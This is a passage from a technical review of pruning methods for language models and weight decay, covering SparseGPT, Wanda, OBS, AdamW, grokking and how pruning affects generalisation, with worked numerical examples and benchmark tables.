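Working from left to right can lead to worse choices. Suppose the two weights from the example sit in one row, with the 2.0 weight on the left. SparseGPT deletes that weight and raises the other to 0.75, which leaves an error of 0.075. If the 2.0 weight is on the right, no later weight can compensate for its removal, so its saliency is 0.2, compared with 0.1875 for the other weight. SparseGPT therefore deletes the other weight, and the error is two and a half times as large as it had to be.

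### Wanda, and what each method ignores

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, did away with the inverse. Their method, Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

|Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of input j over the calibration data. The square of this score is SparseGPT's saliency with every off-diagonal entry of the second-moment matrix set to zero, apart from a constant. Sun and colleagues describe Wanda as a "renaissance of OBD", since it applies the old diagonal formula to a layer's output error. It doesn't adjust the surviving weights, and it can compute its scores 300 times faster than SparseGPT.

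The inputs matter because some are much larger than others. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, in language models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few activations are around 100 times as large as the rest. Setting those activations to zero badly damages the model's predictions. A small weight that multiplies one of them can matter more than a large weight elsewhere, but magnitude pruning deletes the small weight.

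Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, which is mainly about how pruning affects sparse autoencoders, put the three methods in order by how much of the second-moment matrix they use. Treating the two weights in the example as one row of a layer shows the difference:

| Method | Use of the matrix | What it does in the example | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | Ignores it | Deletes the 0.5 weight | 0.5 |
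| Wanda | Uses the diagonal | Deletes the 2.0 weight | 0.2 |
| SparseGPT | Uses all of it | Deletes the 2.0 weight and raises the other to 0.75 | 0.075 |

The figure for SparseGPT assumes the favourable column order.

Wanda also compares weights only within a row, so that every output loses the same share of its connections. Sun and colleagues found that this helped language models, even when they ranked weights by magnitude alone, but saw no such benefit in image classifiers.

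### How much of a language model can go

The first results suggested that a large model could lose half its weights with almost no loss in performance. In 2023, Frantar and Alistarh removed half the weights in the layers of OPT-175B, and its perplexity on a standard set of Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21. Magnitude pruning at the same sparsity raised it to about 43,000. Sun and colleagues found that removing half the weights of LLaMA-2-70B lowered its score on a set of simple tests only from 67.1% to 67.0%. Both teams found that larger models lost less performance when pruned.

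More recent papers have tested smaller models on harder tasks, and the losses are easier to see, though light pruning still does little harm. *AutoAssumption* (2026) reran eleven published methods on LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning. At 20% sparsity, perplexity rose to 6.02 with magnitude pruning and 5.80 with SparseGPT. At 40%, it was 8.59 with magnitude pruning, 6.39 with Wanda and 6.32 with SparseGPT.

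*AutoAssumption* also introduces a new scoring formula, which did better than all eleven, with 6.08 at 40%. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave a model's reasoning on competition mathematics a score of 2.63 after Wanda had removed 20% of its weights, compared with 2.50 before. The difference is small enough to be noise.

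Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, pruned Llama-3.1-8B to 50% sparsity without retraining it, and its average accuracy on eight question-answering tests fell from 74.0% to 67.5% with SparseGPT and 67.0% with Wanda. These methods don't prune the tables that convert between text and activations, so the model kept more than half its weights, 4.5 billion of 8.0 billion, which is still far too many for anyone to read one by one.

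These deletions were unstructured, meaning the zeros could fall anywhere. Ordinary hardware gains little from scattered zeros, so Nvidia, AMD and Meta have built chips that support 2:4 sparsity, in which two of every four consecutive weights are zero. The chip can store the positions of the other two in a few bits and skip half the multiplications. But the method must then delete two weights from each group of four and keep the other two, even when all four are important or all four are unimportant. In Xu and colleagues' test, the pattern reduced accuracy to 59.4% with SparseGPT and 55.3% with Wanda.

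The gap between the two methods is much wider on difficult tasks. In *SpenseGPT*, Lee, Hwang and Rajbhandari (2026) applied 2:4 pruning to the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and left its attention layers dense. The table gives the scores in per cent.

| Test | Dense | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 75.6 | 68.9 | 6.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 65.5 | 53.7 | 15.5 |
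| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 60.2 | 43.1 | 3.8 |

Using the whole second-moment matrix and adjusting the remaining weights evidently makes a large difference here, although the experiment doesn't separate their effects. GPQA questions have four options, so Wanda's 15.5% is below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the pruned model often failed to give a usable answer.

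*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) found this kind of failure in a pruned version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. On programming problems that the dense model had solved, 81% of the pruned model's answers were still correct at 10% sparsity, and 3% never finished their reasoning. At 50%, only 38% were correct and another 38% never finished. Some of the losses at 10% may be due to chance, because such models give different answers from run to run. Pruned models also repeated themselves more often as sparsity rose. Tests with short answers can miss these failures because they give a model little opportunity to get stuck.

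Calibration data also matters, because the second-moment matrix describes only the inputs that the layer received from that data. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), Jiang and colleagues removed whole neurons from Qwen3-8B, amounting to 25% of its weights, with a version of Wanda calibrated on prompts. Average accuracy on AIME fell from 61.4% to 2.2%. When they instead calibrated on the dense model's own answers and gave more weight to the places where pruning did the most damage, the pruned model scored 25.7%. Further training raised the two versions to 41.7% and 48.5%, respectively. Removing a quarter of the weights as whole neurons was therefore much more harmful than removing scattered weights usually is.

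### Higher sparsity with retraining

None of the methods that prune in a single step works well at very high sparsity. Jang and colleagues compared several of them on LLaMA-2-7B, with and without retraining. The table shows perplexity, which is 5.47 for the dense model. The last column gives results for their own gradual, OBD-based method.

| Sparsity | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, retrained | Magnitude, retrained | Gradual pruning |
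|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 26.0 | 7.74 | 7.72 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 13.5 |
| 99% | no valid result | 35.5 | 50.4 | 19.7 |

At 70% sparsity without retraining, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of about 44,000, compared with SparseGPT's 26. After retraining, the two were nearly equal. Laurent and colleagues' finding about image classifiers therefore seems to hold for language models, at least up to 90% sparsity. Beyond that, it matters again which weights are removed, perhaps because so few are left to make up for a bad choice. Hassibi and Stork's warning about retraining fits the results above 90% sparsity better than those at lower sparsity.

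A pruned model can have a usable perplexity and still have lost much of its ability. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also pruned LLaMA-2-7B gradually, but retrained only a small share of its weights to save memory. At 90% sparsity, their model had a perplexity of 21.0, against 1,369 for SparseGPT without retraining. Its average accuracy on seven tests was 38.8%, down from 60.2% for the dense model. The SparseGPT model, which could barely predict text, scored 32.2%, so both pruned models had lost most of the ability these tests measure.

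At 50% sparsity, retraining can recover nearly all the accuracy lost on simple tests. Xu and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text), pruned half of its weights with Wanda and retrained it on 50 billion more tokens. Its average accuracy was 68.1%, against 68.6% for the dense parent. A version pruned in the 2:4 pattern reached 66.7%. The comparison favors the pruned models, which had seen a quarter more text than the parent. But when Xu and colleagues trained the same unstructured sparse network from random weights on all 250 billion tokens, it reached only 67.2%, so the surviving weights seem to have kept something useful from the dense model.

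### What the zeros save

Unstructured sparsity can save time and memory if enough weights are zero and the software is written for it. Jang and colleagues' model with 95% sparsity generated text 3.2 times as fast as the dense one and used about a sixth of the memory. Memory use fell much less than the twentyfold drop in nonzero weights, partly because the computer also has to store the positions of the remaining weights. At 50% sparsity, Xu and colleagues measured no speedup on Google's TPU chips, which have no special support for sparsity.

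The 2:4 pattern could in theory double the speed of the multiplications, but Lee and colleagues found that on an Nvidia B200 the sparse version was sometimes slower than the dense one for small batches of inputs. As a compromise, they prune part of each feed-forward matrix to 2:4 and leave the rest dense. With a quarter of the feed-forward weights at zero, Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8% on the four tests above, compared with 71.7% when dense. Across the settings they tried, text generation was up to 1.2 times as fast.

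## Weight decay: shrinking weights during training

Unlike pruning, weight decay acts on every weight at every training step, so a weight stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. The classical version adds a penalty to the training loss E₀:

E = E₀ + (λ/2) Σ wᵢ²

The number λ sets the strength of the decay. The slope of the penalty along weight i is λwᵢ, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η (which sets the size of the step) becomes

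wᵢ ← (1 − ηλ)wᵢ − η ∂E₀/∂wᵢ

If the learning rate η and the decay coefficient λ are both 0.1, each step shrinks every weight by 1% in addition to the usual gradient update. A weight with no effect on the loss falls to 37% of its starting size in 100 steps. A useful weight settles where the decay and the gradient update balance.

### Why smaller weights can generalise better

Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, analyzed weight decay in a linear network, which adds up its weighted inputs. They assumed that a "teacher" network of the same form, with unknown true weights, supplies the correct answers.

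Decay helps when the training examples leave some combination of weights undetermined. Suppose two inputs are equal in every training example, and the correct output is twice their shared value. Only the sum of the two weights affects the training loss, so weights of 3 and −1 fit as well as weights of 1 and 1. Gradient descent alone never changes the difference between the weights, so any difference in their random starting values remains after training. Very weak decay shrinks the difference to zero and leaves 1 and 1, the smallest weights that fit. On a new example where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, weights of 3 and −1 give an output of 3, while weights of 1 and 1 give 1. The training data don't determine which output is right, but Krogh and Hertz state that the smallest solution is best on average.

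Decay also limits how much a network learns from errors in its training data. Krogh and Hertz added random noise with variance σ² to the correct answers and calculated the error that remains after long training. Along one direction in the space of weights, the expected squared error is

(λ²u² + σ²A) / (λ + A)²

Here u is the true weight in that direction, and A measures how strongly the training inputs vary along it. The term λ²u² comes from shrinking a correct weight, and σ²A comes from fitting noise. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the best strength, λ = σ²/u². If the true weights differ between directions, the best single value is the noise variance σ² divided by the mean squared true weight.

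For example, if the noise variance is 0.2 and the true weight is 1, the best λ is 0.2. In a direction where the inputs hardly vary, with A = 0.1, training without decay gives an error of 2.0, which is worse than the 1.0 from setting the weight to zero. Decay reduces the error to 0.67. Where A is 2, decay only lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.09, so almost all the benefit comes from directions where the data provide little evidence about the weight.

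Krogh and Hertz sum the loss over all training examples, so A grows with the amount of data while the best λ stays the same. Training today usually averages the loss instead, so the equivalent λ falls as the number of examples rises. On this analysis, a network with plenty of data should need less decay.

The formula is hard to use directly because nobody knows the true weights of a real problem, and the noise is rarely known. It also applies to nonlinear networks only near a solution, where a linear approximation holds. When such a network has more weights than training examples, the weights that fit the examples perfectly typically form curved valleys of the error surface. A little decay picks the point in a valley with the smallest weights. Krogh and Hertz admit that they can't prove this is the best choice in general, but they defend it as probably the one most consistent with Ockham's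 razor.

They tested weight decay on the NETtalk pronunciation task, using a network with 40 hidden units and about 8,400 weights. They trained it on between 400 and 5,000 words and tested it on 1,000 others. After 300 passes through the training data, the squared error on the test words was clearly lower with λ = 0.00008 than without decay. The share of wrong speech sounds also fell, but by less. Decay still had an advantage when they compared the lowest test errors reached at any point in training, so stopping early would not have given the same benefit. Values of 0.00005 and 0.0001 gave basically the same results, but that is a narrow range, and this was the only real task they tried.

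### Why decay rarely produces zeros

Take a single weight with the loss h(w − u)²/2, where u is the value that fits best and h is the curvature. Adding the squared penalty moves the minimum to

w = hu / (h + λ)

With h = 1, u = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, the weight settles at 0.045. The penalty's pull is λw, which weakens as the weight shrinks, so even a slight pull from the data keeps the weight from reaching zero. Shrinking this weight to 0.001 would take a λ of 49, which would also shrink a weight of 2 to 0.04.

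An absolute-value (L1) penalty, λ|w|, pulls a weight toward zero with a constant force λ, however small the weight is. In the example, the data pull the weight away from zero with a force of at most hu = 0.05, which is less than the penalty's pull of 0.1, so the weight ends at exactly 0. A weight with u = 2 ends at 1.9, compared with 1.82 under the squared (L2) penalty. The L1 penalty therefore removes weak weights and shrinks this strong one less. Ordinary gradient steps can jump back and forth across zero, so the training algorithm needs a rule that stops a weight at zero.

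Someone who wants a sparse network therefore needs a method other than ordinary weight decay, such as an L1 penalty, pruning after training, or Gao and colleagues' approach of keeping most weights at zero throughout training.

### Counting weights and counting bits

Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990), in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*, wanted a penalty that roughly counts the weights in use. Their method, weight elimination, replaces the squared penalty with

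λ Σ (wᵢ/w₀)² / (1 + (wᵢ/w₀)²)

The user chooses w₀, the size at which a weight begins to count as large. A weight much larger than w₀ adds about λ to the penalty, whatever its exact size, while a much smaller one adds almost nothing. If w₀ is much larger than all the weights, the formula becomes ordinary weight decay, which Hinton and Le Cun had each proposed in 1987.

Ordinary weight decay spreads a signal over several duplicate connections, while weight elimination can concentrate it in one, which leaves a reader fewer connections to trace. Suppose two weights carry the same signal and must add up to 4. The squared penalty is lower for two weights of 2 (2² + 2² = 8) than for a single weight of 4 (4² = 16). With w₀ = 1, the weight elimination penalty is higher for two weights of 2 (1.6λ) than for a single weight of 4 (0.94λ). The weight elimination penalty is still quadratic near zero, however,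 so it makes weak weights tiny but not exactly zero.

Mozer and Smolensky had complained that someone has to keep balancing such a penalty against the error. Weigend and colleagues automated this by starting λ at zero and adjusting it after each pass through the data. They raised it slightly while training went well and cut it by 10% if the error had clearly worsened.

On yearly sunspot counts, their method left three hidden units, and the network had half the prediction error of a standard statistical model. They also tried to predict the next day's change in the exchange rate between the German mark and the US dollar. That network started with 61 inputs and five hidden units, and the method left only one or two of the hidden units. The network explained between 2.5% and 4% of the variance in new data, while networks trained without any safeguard overfit almost from the start. Adding noise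 to the inputs also prevented overfitting.

Weigend and colleagues claim that weight elimination "enhances the interpretability of the solution". They had scaled all the inputs to the same range, so the size of a weight indicated how important its input was. But the surviving hidden units operated in a nearly linear range, and a purely linear network predicted about as well. Interpreting this network was therefore much like interpreting a regression with a few important variables. Weigend and colleagues didn't test whether people could use the weights to explain or predict the network's behaviour.

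The penalty can also be understood as the length of a message. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* describes a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs. Complicated weights make the first part of the message longer, and a poor fit makes the second part longer.

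An efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable values. If the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits for a weight rises with its square, and minimising the length of the whole message is the same as training with weight decay. Here λ is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the weights, which matches Krogh and Hertz's formula. If the weights have a variance of 1, a weight of 2 takes about 2.9 bits more than a weight of 0, while a weight of 0.05 takes only 0.002 bits more, so changing it to zero would save almost nothing.

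Hinton and van Camp objected that this code sends every weight at the same high precision. They proposed adding noise to each weight and learning how much noise it can tolerate. A weight that tolerates a lot needs few bits, and one whose value doesn't matter at all needs none. They also suggested using several bell curves, for example one near 0 and another near 1, for networks in which a few weights are large and the rest are negligible. This comes closer to rewarding sparsity than ordinary decay does.

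### AdamW and the effective learning rate

The training algorithm Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent slopes. If the loss includes a penalty on the weights, Adam divides the penalty's slope too, so weights with larger typical slopes are pulled less strongly towards zero. Suppose two weights are both 1, with typical slopes of 10 and 1. With λ = 0.1, Adam pulls the first towards zero about a tenth as hard as the second. Loshchilov and Hutter's version, AdamW, calculates Adam's update from the data alone and then subtracts ηλw separately, so both weights shrink by the same fraction. This "decoupled decay" is no longer equivalent to adding a squared penalty to the loss. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) describes λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language models.

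Normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size, also change how decay acts in modern networks. Doubling every weight in a matrix just before such a layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, point out that penalising the size of such a matrix can't be the main reason decay helps. For many matrices in language models, though, doubling the weights leaves the outputs only approximately unchanged.

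The size of the weights affects how fast the matrix changes direction, because a step of a given length turns a matrix with small weights through a larger angle than one with large weights. The size of a step relative to the size of the weights is called the effective learning rate.

A simple calculation shows how decay controls it. Let R be the length of the list of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and U the length of the update before multiplying by η. The updates are roughly at right angles to the weights, so by Pythagoras each one adds η²U² to R². Decay removes about 2ηλR². The two balance when R² = ηU²/(2λ), and each step then turns the weights through an angle of about

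ηU/R = √(2ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the angle is 0.8 degrees. Raising λ to 0.4 doubles it. The calculation ignores the similarity between successive updates, but the angle also depends mainly on ηλ in Wen and colleagues' fuller model.

D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, tested this account on GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They trained it without decay and varied the learning rate to match the effective learning rate of runs with λ at 0.1 and 0.3. The loss followed the same course as in those runs. An ordinary squared penalty gave the same improvement as AdamW's decoupled weight decay.

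This worked only with 32-bit numbers. The runs without decay broke down in the less precise 16-bit format used to train most language models. In a separate test with longer texts and a higher learning rate, all three 16-bit runs without decay failed late in training, while training with decay stayed stable. Decay is therefore useful in practice even where another learning-rate schedule could in principle replace it.

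Wen and colleagues replaced decay with Hyperball, a method that resets each weight matrix to its original overall size after every step. They compared the two methods using Muon, a newer training algorithm that updates each matrix as a whole. In models with 1.2 billion weights, by their measure of speedup, Muon with decay needed about 10% less data than AdamW to reach the same loss, and Muon with Hyperball needed 20–30% less. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) attributes the method's behaviour to a larger effective learning rate early in training.

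In *HyperTransfer*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went further and matched the two methods' effective learning rates, which made each method reproduce the other's loss curve almost exactly. These networks can therefore learn in the same way whether their weights shrink or stay the same size, so small weights don't show that their functions are simple or easy to interpret.

### Does decay still prevent overfitting?

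Whether weight decay reduces overfitting in language models depends largely on whether they see the same text more than once. D'Angelo and colleagues found that their GPT-2 models hardly overfit even without decay, with almost no gap between training and test loss, because they saw nearly all of the text only once.

Other results with fresh text vary. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1 billion weights gained nothing from decay in a single pass through 96 billion tokens, and learned faster without it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that a λ of 0.5 usually beat 0.1 in shorter runs but not in the longest. Han and colleagues likewise found that the best λ for test loss was between 0.5 and 1.0 with 20 tokens of training text per weight, but that 0.1 was the best value they tried with 140. The last two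 results are consistent with decay mainly speeding up early progress.

*Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that the penalty itself is useful. Constant decay leaves weights slightly away from the values that fit best, like the 0.045 in the earlier example. Apte made the decay fade as the learning rate fell, which removes this bias in the long run. With this change, a mixture-of-experts model with 932 million weights reached the ordinary run's best test loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000.

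With repeated text, decay clearly reduces overfitting. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, gave models only 200 million tokens to learn from and searched for the best settings at each size:

| Weights in the model | Passes through the text | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 |

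The largest models needed about 30 times the usual decay. With standard decay, the model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than the one with 600 million, but larger models always did better once decay was tuned. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also found that more repetition required more decay, although the need was greatest in its small models. That study set the amount of text in proportion to model size, so its small models probably had the least data, which would fit Krogh and Hertz's analysis.

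*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the trade-off by training hundreds of models with up to 1 billion weights. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the extra loss from repetition by about 70%, as measured by one coefficient in the paper's formula. But it raised the loss at every computing budget when models saw the text only once. This seems to conflict with Han and colleagues' preference for stronger decay, but the two teams may have used different learning rates, which change the effect of λ.

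Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 250 million distinct tokens with a large computing budget. Models trained with strong decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for standard decay. For each decay setting, they used the model size and number of passes over the data that their formula recommended.

It is less clear how decay prevents overfitting. D'Angelo and colleagues trained image classifiers that ended with the same training loss and total weight size but made different numbers of mistakes on new images. Those that started with a large learning rate did better, so the final size of the weights can't explain the difference. The researchers propose that decay keeps the updates noisy by stopping the loss from falling too close to zero. They suggest this noise steers training towards functions that change less when the weights move. They conclude that decay is "never useful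 as an explicit regularizer". The experiments with repeated text don't refute this, because they measure only how much decay reduces overfitting.

Even with fresh text, the loss at the end of pretraining may not reflect some benefits of decay. Han and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion weights on 140 tokens per weight. Increasing λ from 0.1 to 0.3 raised its test loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better on reasoning tasks after finetuning. In a set of models trained on 20 tokens per weight, stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training and test loss.

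### Pressure towards low rank

Weight decay rarely makes individual weights zero, but it can lower the rank of a whole matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the matrix's output. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because the second row is twice the first, even though none of its entries is zero.

The effect arises when a network multiplies two matrices. Suppose the network depends only on the product of two weights, a and b, and that product has to be 0.09. The squared penalty, (a² + b²)/2, is smallest when both weights are 0.3, where it equals the product, 0.09. Squared decay on the two weights therefore acts as an absolute-value penalty on their product. Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same holds for matrices in attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. In that case, the absolute-value penalty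 applies to the strength of each separate direction in the matrix product, and it can shrink weak directions to zero.

The usual amount of weight decay may be too weak to lower the rank of weight matrices much. When Han and colleagues trained models with 1 billion weights, λ = 0.1 left the attention matrices with nearly full rank. Raising λ to 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the matrix product that determines which tokens attend to which, but had little effect on the product that determines what information they pass on. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that stronger decay lowered the rank of weight matrices in networks for images, speech and text.

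Lower rank gives a reader fewer directions to study, but each direction can still mix many neurons. Some evidence suggests that decay makes information easier to find. Han and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the sentiment or topic of a text from a model's activations, and these were generally more accurate when the model had been pretrained with stronger decay. This result doesn't show how the model uses the information, or that a person could follow the weights.

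### Grokking

Grokking is the clearest case in which weight decay appears to have made a network easier to understand. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, begins to answer new ones correctly. A common test is modular addition, the clock arithmetic mentioned earlier. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 12,769 possible pairs, and the network might train on 30% of them. It soon gets all of these right but most of the others wrong. Long afterwards, its error on the others drops sharply.

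Nanda, Chan and colleagues, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), found that such a transformer had learned to represent each number as an angle and add the angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. Because angles wrap around after 360 degrees, the network doesn't need a separate rule for totals that are too large.

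The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with formulas such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The network then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of the angle for a + b − c, which is highest when c is correct. If the numbers were spaced evenly around one circle, the correct answer would score 1 and the next number along would score 0.998, a difference too small to be reliable. The network therefore uses several frequencies, each wrapping the numbers around the circle a different number of times. Adding the scores from these frequencies gives the correct answer a clearly higher total than the others. Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing particular frequencies and measuring the effect.

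They also found that the change was less sudden inside the network than it looked from outside. The network memorised the examples, then gradually built the method based on angles while its memorised answers were still in place. Its error on new pairs fell sharply only in the last stage, when it lost the memorised answers. The sum of the squared weights also fell sharply in this stage. One simple explanation is that once the general method can produce the answers, the weights used for memorising add little to the fit, so the gradient no longer counteracts decay and these weights shrink.

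Yunis repeated the experiment with different amounts of data and decay. With 30% of the pairs and λ = 1.0, the network grokked, and the rank of its weight matrices dropped at about the same time. With the same data but no decay, neither happened before training ended. Decay was unnecessary when there was more data. A network without decay generalised gradually with 70% of the pairs, and with 90% its weights moved to low rank from the start of training. Decay therefore seems to matter most when memorising and the general method fit the training data equally well.

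In all these runs, networks that generalised well had lower rank, with or without decay. Yunis trained other networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. Their middle layers had higher rank than those of networks trained on the true labels. Low rank may therefore be a sign that a network has found a pattern, though these comparisons don't show that low rank causes generalisation.

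Weight decay helped make the modular addition network explainable by removing a second way of producing the answers, but it didn't leave a short list of nonzero weights to read. The simple structure was in the handful of frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues saw it only after applying Fourier transforms to the weights and activations. Fourier transforms were a natural choice for clock arithmetic, but for most of what a language model does, nobody knows in advance which transformation would reveal a simple method, if there is one.

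## Whether pruned networks generalise better

Weight decay makes it harder for a network to fit errors in its training data. Pruning does this more crudely, by removing weights that could have helped fit those errors. Pruned networks often make fewer mistakes on new data, as Le Cun and colleagues' digit network did. But people who prune a network usually also train it for longer, so the improvement may come from the extra training.

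### The case for fewer weights

A linear network shows how extra weights can cause overfitting. Suppose it has p weights and learns from n examples by minimising the squared error. Its inputs are independent random numbers from a bell curve, and the correct answers contain noise with variance σ². If p is less than n − 1, fitting the noise raises the average squared error on new examples by

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

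With 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, the error from noise is 1.02 for 50 weights and 0.11 for 10. If 40 of the 50 inputs are irrelevant, deleting their weights removes about nine-tenths of this error. Deleting a weight that matters adds a different error, because the network can no longer represent the true pattern. Nobody knows in advance which weights matter, and choosing them with the same noisy data loses some of the benefit.

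Hassibi and Stork relied on the same general argument, and their best evidence was a network for the NETtalk pronunciation task. They used OBS to reduce it from 5,546 weights to 2,438, retrained it, and pruned it again to 1,560. Its test error fell about 11%, from 5,259 to 4,701. However, they give no result for an unpruned network with the same extra training. On the three MONK's logic problems, OBS deleted between 62% and 90% of the weights without changing the test accuracy, which was already perfect on two of them.

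In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a 1993 follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared OBS with OBD on an artificial classification problem, using a network with 64 weights trained on 1,000 examples. With OBS and no retraining, the test error fell steadily until 22 weights had been removed. With OBD, the test error moved erratically and tended to rise, even though the network was retrained for 60 passes through the data after each deletion.

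Their explanation is that retraining a heavily pruned network makes it fit the noise in the training data again. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two methods also delete different weights.

They also tested whether pruning adds anything to early stopping, which means ending training when the error on held-out data is lowest. OBS reduced the error of an early-stopped network further, and the error was lowest after 17 weights were deleted. This probably overstates the benefit of OBS a little, since they used the same test set to decide when to stop training and to measure the improvement. In a network that controlled a photocopier, OBS removed 31 of 65 weights and the test error barely changed, from 0.0124 to 0.012. OBD with retraining raised it to 0.023.

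### Networks that can fit everything

The noise formula grows without limit as the number of weights approaches the number of examples. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, and can even memorise a whole dataset of random labels. In the linear network, once p is greater than n + 1, many different settings of the weights fit every example perfectly. If training picks the smallest weights that fit, the error from noise becomes

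σ²n / (p − n − 1)

The table gives the error from noise for 100 examples and a noise variance of 1.

| Weights | Error from noise |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

The network with 1,000 weights fits all the noise, but the noise does no more harm than in a network with 10. When a network has barely enough weights to fit the examples, fitting the noise usually takes large weights, which distort the output for new inputs. A network with many more weights can spread the noise thinly across them, but it also spreads the true pattern thinly, which causes a separate error. A larger network therefore does better overall only if the extra weights also help to represent the pattern.

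Researchers call this double descent, because the test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. It makes the number of weights a poor guide to overfitting. In the example, pruning from 1,000 weights to 200 would make the error from noise nine times as large, while pruning further to 10 would return it to its original level. Theorists have also derived upper limits on overfitting that depend on the number of weights, but for large networks these limits are often too loose to be useful. Lowering the limit on a classifier's error from 300% to 200%, for example, doesn't help much, because the error can't exceed 100% anyway.

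He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, found a similar pattern when they pruned real networks. They gave 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images wrong labels, then repeatedly deleted a fifth of the remaining weights and retrained. Light pruning changed little. At intermediate sparsity, the networks still fitted nearly all the training labels but did worse on new images than the dense network. At higher sparsity, they could no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy rose well above the dense network's. When too few weights were left, both training and test accuracy collapsed.

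The dip appeared even when He and colleagues deleted weights at random. It rarely appeared when the labels were correct, perhaps because it was too small to distinguish from variation between runs.

### Extra training, noise or deletion?

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, argue that pruning can help a network generalise by disturbing it during training. They define instability as the share of its test accuracy that a network loses immediately after a deletion. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% is an instability of 0.25.

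In one study, researchers pruned filters, units that look for one pattern across an image, from two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They removed the same number from each layer but varied which ones they removed and how many at a time. More disruptive pruning usually led to higher final accuracy. Deleting the largest filters worked better than deleting the smallest, which is what magnitude pruning does. This raises doubts about methods such as OBS, which are designed to disturb the network as little as possible.

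In another test, Bartoldson and colleagues set filters to zero for 50 batches of training images and then let them learn again. Final accuracy was about the same as with permanent deletion, so the improvement didn't depend on having fewer weights. Adding random noise to the weights for long enough also helped. But too much disruption was harmful, and when they deleted 59% of one network's weights instead of 46%, removing the largest filters no longer had an advantage. Most of these networks were trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images, so they probably overfitted more than usual, which gave pruning more to correct.

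In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of training time and network size separately. To prune a network, they repeatedly deleted a fifth of the remaining weights, reset the learning rate to its earlier, higher value and trained again. They compared the pruned networks with dense networks trained on the same schedule without pruning, and with narrower dense networks trained for the usual time.

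| Training labels | Longer training, no deletion | Narrower network, usual training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Matches or beats pruning | Worse than pruning on 4 of 5 benchmarks |
| Partly random | Worse than pruning on 9 of 13 benchmarks | At most 2.1 points worse than pruning |

When the training labels are correct, extra training accounts for the improvement from pruning. Training the unpruned version of VGG-16, an image classifier, for longer did as well as pruning it at every sparsity up to about 99%. Having fewer weights helps when some labels are wrong. Pruning cut VGG-16's test error by 5.2 percentage points when 15% of the labels were wrong, and by 34.6 points when 60% were.

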